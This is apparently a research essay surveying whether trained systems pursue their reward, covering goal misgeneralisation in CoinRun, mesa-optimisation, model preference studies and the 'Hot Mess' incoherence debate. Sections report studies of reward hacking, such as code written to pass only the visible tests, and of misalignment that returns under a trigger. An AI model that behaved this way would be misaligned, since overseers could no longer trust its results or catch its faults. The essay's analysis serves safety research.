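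Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that two rewards are enough for the two-button task even without memory. Pressing red earns (0, 0) and pressing green earns (1, −1). A policy is acceptable if its discounted total is at least 2 for the first reward and at least −8 for the second. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot starts in the kitchen, the first total is 0 for pressing only red, 10 for pressing only green, 5.3 for pressing green only in the kitchen, and 4.7 for pressing green only in the hall. The second total is the negative of the first, so only the last two policies pass.

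The second reward is the first with its sign changed, so the two thresholds require the first reward's total to lie between 2 and 8. The extra expressive power therefore comes from limiting the total instead of maximising it. Miura proves that thresholds of this kind can pick out any set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy visits the same states and takes the same actions in them as an unacceptable one. Bowling and colleagues note that going beyond a single reward in this way means giving up at least one of their conditions.

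The best argument for several rewards is that they let an agent adapt to new priorities without relearning. Suppose an agent estimates that one plan is worth 8 in food and 2 in safety, and another is worth 3 and 6. With equal weights, the first plan wins by 10 to 9. If safety later counts double, the second wins by 15 to 12, and an agent that kept the estimates separate can switch at once. An agent that saw only the sums would have to learn again from new experience. This is a good reason to give a machine several signals, but it doesn't show that one combined signal could never produce general ability.

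Vamplew and colleagues also argue that hunger and pain can't share a single reward, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for days. But a single reward can depend on the state of the body, so that food is worth little after a meal and a great deal after a fast. The formula for such a reward then becomes complicated. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, raises this problem for human motives. The average innovator earns little from innovating, so a defender of reward maximisation may add a sense of calling or personal fulfilment to the reward. Glukhov objects that once the reward includes everything that might motivate a person, nobody can say exactly what the person maximises or how the person knows what it is.

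### Why redescription is cheap

Any policy that assigns one action to each state is optimal under a reward of 0 for those actions and −1 for all others. Even a robot that drives into the nearest wall and stays there maximises a reward defined this way. In this sense, every agent with such a policy maximises something, whether or not it is intelligent.

Similar tricks work for learning processes. In the 1970s the mathematician Charles Conley proved that every continuous flow on a compact space has a function that never rises along any path. For a network's parameters, a compact space is a closed, bounded region that training never leaves. The function stays constant where motion is recurrent, meaning that the process can return to its starting point, perhaps with the help of arbitrarily small nudges, and it falls everywhere else.

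For the spiral with two parameters, the squared distance from the origin is such a function. For the pure rotation, every path is a circle, so Conley's function is constant along all of them and does not show which way the process moves. The same is true of an agent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors. The function can also fall in a process that involves no learning. For example, the temperature difference between a cup of coffee and the room falls steadily as the coffee cools. Training moves in noisy steps and may not stay in a limited region, so the theorem applies to it only as an idealisation. Even then, the theorem guarantees that a function exists but does not identify it, and finding one may require knowing where the process goes.

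Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth markets*, prove a companion result about games. Every continuous process on a list of numbers is simultaneous gradient ascent in some game. One way to construct the game is to give each parameter its own player. In the spiral, x changes at the rate −2x − y and y at the rate x − 2y. Let the first player choose x to raise

−x² − xy,

and let the second choose y to raise

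xy − y².

The slope of the first expression with respect to x is −2x − y, and the slope of the second with respect to y is x − 2y. So the spiral is a game between two maximisers, although it has no potential function.

The same construction would describe a network with a billion parameters as a billion players. Together, their objectives would contain the whole update rule and be no easier to understand than the rule itself. Balduzzi and colleagues also observe that any smooth update field is the gradient of a single expression if stop-gradients are allowed. For the spiral, that expression is the sum of the two objectives, with y treated as fixed in −xy and x in xy. So a loss with a stop-gradient, like BYOL's, is not by itself evidence that the updates have any special structure.

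Describing a process as a game also doesn't give it the guarantees of gradient descent. In *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, Letcher (2020) constructs a two-player game with only one resting point, where both players could lower their losses by moving in any direction. Any method that avoids this point, as a reasonable method should, must either never settle or drive both losses to infinity. Mild conditions rule this out when there is only one loss. Letcher leaves open whether the games engineers use, such as adversarial image generation, have this problem.

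### Agents that choose their own goals

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) distinguishes learning from other kinds of change because it improves performance, as measured by an objective function, at least on average or in the long run. Wear and tear also changes a robot, but makes it worse. Since this definition of learning includes an objective, we can't count it as a discovery that every learner has one. An observer could choose the measure of performance afterwards, and the definition doesn't require the learner to use that measure or its gradient.

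Gershman doubts that a single ultimate objective can account for all intelligence and suggests that human-like intelligence may depend on the ability to create new objectives. In his model, an agent repeatedly picks a goal, such as reaching a certain place, and receives a reward of 1 when it is there. The agent picks each goal using a higher-level rule, called the subjective function because it depends on what the agent currently expects.

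The main example uses the errors that drive temporal-difference learning, the gaps between target and estimate. In the discounted sum of all future errors, every later estimate appears once with a plus sign, as part of a target, and once with a minus sign, so these estimates cancel. What remains is

U = V − V̂,

where V is the true value of pursuing the goal from the current state and V̂ is the agent's estimate. The cancellation requires the estimates to stay fixed while the agent computes the errors.

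| Goal | True value V | Estimate V̂ | Expected surprise U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maze it has mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A maze it is starting to solve | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A maze with no exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises U picks the second maze, learns it until its estimate is correct, and moves on. Unlike the curious agents that got stuck in front of a television, it would not seek randomness for its own sake, because good and bad surprises cancel on average once the estimate is correct. However, the agent can't know U exactly without knowing V, so it has to predict which goals will turn out better than it expects.

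Gershman relates this to findings that people get used to good fortune and that their momentary happiness tracks recent surprises in a gambling task. These findings fit the theory but don't show that it produces general ability. The proposal still has an objective, since a designer writes the formula for U. Gershman acknowledges that one can describe such an agent as an ordinary reward maximiser by counting its goals and expectations as part of the state. He argues for keeping the two levels separate because an agent that has fixed a goal can plan in a much smaller space, and because people seem to work this way.

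### When a redescription explains something

A suitable function nearly always exists, so its existence alone explains nothing. It helps to ask whether someone stated the function before seeing the result, whether it is simpler than the process it describes, and whether changing it changes what the system learns. The answers differ among the functions discussed so far.

| Description | Stated beforehand | Simpler than the process | Changing it changes learning |
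|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO's 2 arcsin √p | No | Yes | Yes |
| Squared distance from linear TD's solution | No | Yes | No |
| A game with one player per parameter | No | No | Yes |
| Conley's function for a training run | No | No | No |

The next-token loss passes all three tests. It fits on one line, designers choose it in advance, and changing the weight of mathematics or code in it changes what the model can do. People identified GRPO's function only after they had used the algorithm, but a designer can change that function, including the weight it puts on each question, by leaving out the division by the standard deviation. The squared distance helps mathematicians prove that TD learning converges, but the algorithm never uses it, so a designer has nothing to adjust. Changing the objectives in the game changes learning, but only because they are the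 update rule in another form.

The free-energy principle does poorly on these tests when p is left open, and better when a researcher specifies p for a particular animal and predicts its behaviour. Abel and colleagues mention similar work that defines a task as bringing an agent's experience close to a chosen target distribution. A designer can change that target and see whether the behaviour changes too.

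"Reward is enough" likewise becomes testable when someone specifies the reward and the environment. Glukhov objects that a robot rewarded only for cleanliness might get rid of the utensils, the pets and the family, and that an intelligent human would have to add constraints to prevent this. The objection works because cleanliness is a specific reward whose consequences can be worked out. If the reward could be whatever the robot turned out to maximise, no behaviour would count against the claim.

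## Does a system trained on an objective come to pursue it?

A robot rewarded for cleanliness during training may come to aim at cleanliness, at something else, or at nothing. Because the reward is part of the training process and not of the finished robot, evidence of an aim would have to come from how the robot works or from what it does when circumstances change.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the usual vocabulary for this distinction. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent searches through possible weights, and the quantity it uses to compare them is the base objective.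 The network it finds might also run a search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing one. The quantity the network uses to compare plans is then its learned objective, or mesa-objective. The network acquires this objective because it happened to produce good results in training, not because anyone wrote it.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also defines a behavioural objective, the one an observer would infer from what a system does. Even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap, just as every fixed policy maximises some reward. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence about a learned objective. Suppose all the doors in a set of training mazes are red, and an agent earns a reward for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will do equally well in training. In a maze with blue doors and a red box,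 the first will go to a door and the second to the box.

### Running past the coin

In 2019 this was mostly conjecture. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) then provided examples from simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Only the coin earns points. During training the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

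Going to the coin and going to the end earn the same reward on the training levels, so the habit the agent learns depends on which is easier for the network to learn. If the coin is away from the end in 2% of levels, an agent that always misses those coins averages 9.8 points instead of 10. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour on new levels, and that more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them everywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent behaved correctly when it kept learning on the altered levels without any information about rewards there.

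One agent learned to open chests with keys in mazes where keys were scarce. Given more keys than chests, it tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although only opening chests earned a reward. Another agent learned to find a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

Any behaviour maximises some reward, so Langosco and colleagues needed a stricter definition of pursuing the wrong goal. They compare whether an agent's behaviour is better explained by maximising some simple reward or by following a fixed rule. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and maximising a simple reward explains its behaviour better. "Move right" fits the CoinRun agents well but not perfectly, because they missed the coin less often than they would have if they could not see it. The part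 of the network that chose actions and the part that predicted rewards had also learned different substitutes for the coin, so it is doubtful that the network had a single goal.

### Does reward become the aim?

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a reward need not become an agent's goal, even when the environment stays the same. In a policy gradient method, the reward only scales the updates, so the network need not represent it. XLand's agents, for instance, never received their reward as an input.

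Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to bin the rubbish, such as recognising it and reaching for it. If the robot later discovers that the button causes these changes, it has no obvious reason to press the button itself, because its training strengthened decisions about rubbish, not buttons. Turner counts an agent as aiming at reward if it reliably chooses the reward when it can have either the reward or the completed task, but not both.

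One objection is that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward, so it should select agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects equally strongly for wanting anything that coincides with reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when rubbish enters the bin, it gets the same score whether it wants the reward or wants the rubbish in the bin.

A better objection concerns the learning algorithm. Value iteration, an older method, keeps a table of how much future reward each state leads to, updates it until the values settle, and then picks the actions with the highest values. Such an agent does choose its actions for the reward they lead to. Turner acknowledges this, but argues that the method's guarantees depend on a thoroughness that no real-world agent could achieve. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy gradient methods that do not use a model of the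 environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms have reward as their target.

Language models raise a problem that Turner said he had not analysed. His robot learns to handle rubbish before it knows anything about buttons, but a pretrained model has already read about rewards and about machines that pursue them. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen reasoning about reward that the model already does. Observers can't easily tell whether this has happened. A model that writes code to fool a test gets a higher reward, but it might be trying to pass the test, please the user, get the reward or only finish the task.

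### The same reward under different instructions

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, for instance by writing code that passes the visible tests but fails on anything else. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that learned such tricks during reinforcement learning. Learning these tricks led the models to misbehave well beyond the original tasks, but how far the misbehaviour spread depended on how the training instructions described the tricks.

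*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern. Misalignment rose when its models began to exploit the reward, but not in runs where they never learned to. When the training prompts presented the exploit as acceptable, the models scored about as well on the misalignment tests as those that had never learned it. Rewarding the same exploit therefore affected the models' other behaviour differently depending on how the prompts presented it.

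Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, had used a similar technique in supervised fine-tuning. When the training examples contained code that worked only on the given tests, they changed the prompts to ask for such code. The models then learned less of this behavior and kept most of the useful skills. Prompts that drew out the behavior before training gave the best protection.

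The arithmetic of the loss suggests a reason. When a model chooses between two options, a training example pushes up the score of the option it contains with strength 1 − p, where p is that option's current probability. If an ordinary prompt gives the cheating code a probability of 0.1, the push is 0.9. If the new prompt raises the probability to 0.8 before training starts, the push is only 0.2, so there is less change to carry over to other situations. This can't be the whole explanation, because the wording of the prompt may also affect where the change applies.

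*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to get the protection without the prompts, by training a model on artificial documents which said that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this view when questioned, even under pressure and in debate, but the training did not prevent the wider misalignment. What a model says about its values may therefore be a poor guide to how a reward will change it. The prompts have limits too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour, which returns when a prompt contains the right trigger.

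### Do language models have consistent preferences?

If training had given a language model one overall goal, its choices should at least be consistent. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested this on 23 models, using 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each question asked the model which of two events it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers repeated each question and presented the events in both orders.

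They then fitted a utility to each event, written as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²)),

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This description fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

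One of their own results is evidence against a single goal of the usual kind. GPT-4o discounted delayed money hyperbolically, as people often do. For example, if a sum n months away is worth 1/(1 + n) of its face value, 100 dollars now is worth more than 150 dollars next month, which is worth only 75. If both are delayed by another year, they are worth 7.7 and 10.7, so the larger sum is now preferred. Delaying both sums equally has reversed the preference, which violates the fifth of the conditions that Bowling and colleagues showed a reward must meet.

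The forced choice may also create preferences that the model would not otherwise express. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Another group found that, at every level of capability, models that prefer A to B often fail to prefer an improved version of A.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate models' behavior. They first repeated the measurements on seven newer models and found that the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They promised each model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model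 had earlier ranked either high or low. Other language models compared the texts without seeing the promises.

| What the prompt contained | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high | An outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" at the task | "You are skilled" at it | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

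The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The appeal shows that the models could have done better, and the harmful outcomes show that they did not simply ignore the promises. A made-up competition may still be too weak a test. But *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from decisions under uncertainty predicted later actions, and did so much better than models' stated preferences. The inferred preferences were specific to a task, such as how to weigh a false alarm against a missed case. I think the evidence so far supports many local regularities more than a single goal behind them all.

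### Are their errors systematic?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question through mistakes. A model with the wrong goal should fail in the same way every time, while a model without a stable goal should fail differently on each attempt. They gave the same task to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around that average. If the right answer is 0, a model that always answers 2 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 2 half the time and −2 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

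The tasks included exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose with size, and that trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser by predicting each step of a descent towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger transformers got closer to the lowest point, but as size increased, their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistency between attempts). Averaging several attempts reduces variance, but an agent that acts in the world often cannot undo an action and try again.

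Error-incoherence can rise as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose a program must pass one test, the model succeeds with probability p, and a failure counts as an error of 1. The total error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence, the variance divided by the total error, is p. A model that passes 99% of the time therefore scores 0.99 and one that passes half the time scores 0.5, although few people would call the better model more incoherent. The better model could also have the orderly preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found, so the two papers contradict each other less than one would expect from their titles. This arithmetic does not explain the effect of length, because on the software tasks, runs with more actions than usual scored about the same as shorter ones but had more incoherent errors.

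Critics made related points soon after publication. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's technical definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning, and that the paper and its publicity switch between the two. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments do not establish the paper's conclusion. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the paper's raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend. Hägele and colleagues themselves say that none of their tasks had a badly specified reward. They expect that where the reward is wrong, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the models that learned to exploit a reward.

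Graham and colleagues examined models of that kind. They wrote 175 clear questions with either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, so that confusion or indifference could not easily explain a change of answer. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers so that no speaker could sincerely hold positions from two different groups. The score is the entropy of the groups, which is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible and 0.69 if they split evenly into two groups.

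Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged only 0.06 and took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour scored between 0.10 and 0.85 higher. The largest increase multiplies the effective number of positions by 2.3. A model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another, trained on facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, was equally likely to answer "Hitler" whether users asked about its identity or their own. Mixing ordinary data into the training of two politically slanted models restored their consistency, though after only a few trials.

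The test is lenient by design, so the low scores do not prove that the leading models are coherent, and the high scores are more informative. Researchers often measure misalignment by the rate of bad answers, but that rate can rise even if the model has not acquired a stable bad goal.

### Is predicting tokens a goal?

Richard Sutton, whose reward hypothesis treats every goal as maximising reward, doubts that language models have a goal. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he called having a goal the essence of intelligence and said of next-token prediction, "It's not a substantive goal," because predictions do not influence the tokens that arrive. He also argued that a model in conversation cannot find out whether it said the right thing, because nothing in its training defines the right thing to say. An agent that learns from rewards can check, and can keep learning from what happens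 to it.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that prediction is a goal, though not one about the outside world. He said that a model guessing the next token and adjusting to the answer resembles reinforcement learning over a very short horizon. He added that developers now train language models to solve mathematical problems, and that one had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Such a model seems to have the goal of getting the answer right. Sutton conceded that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and that these models are in some way given that goal, but he considers mathematics closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves.

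Sutton is right that low prediction error is an unlikely aim for a pretrained model. A model with that aim could make its own text very easy to predict by repeating one word for ever, much as an animal could avoid surprise by staying in a dark room. But this would not lower the training loss, which is computed on text that is already written and that the model can only try to match. Hägele and colleagues similarly write that language models are not optimisers before reinforcement learning and have to be trained to act like them.

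A model without a standing goal of its own doesn't necessarily lack intelligence. John McCarthy's definition, which Sutton quotes, concerns the ability to achieve goals, and a system can have much of that ability without such a goal. Pretrained models, for example, solve word problems when a prompt supplies the task. Requiring the goal to belong to the system adds a condition to the definition, and no one can refute that condition by citing the exam scores of a model with no goal.

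Post-training objectives do depend on the results of what a model writes, such as whether an answer is correct or an instruction is followed. As with the CoinRun agents, though, training on these objectives may not make the model adopt them as aims. A reward for correct answers may instead produce a habit of giving whatever answers the checker accepts.

Sutton's alternative faces this question too. He wants agents that learn throughout their lives from a stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and on Turner's argument the reward would shape them without necessarily becoming their aim. But continual learning could correct an agent's behaviour after deployment. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* separates the states an agent steers towards from the measure by which it learns, and notes that learning stops at deployment in a system with a training cut-off but continues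 in people. A CoinRun agent that kept learning from rewards after the coin moved would earn less whenever it ran past the coin, and could learn to turn back.
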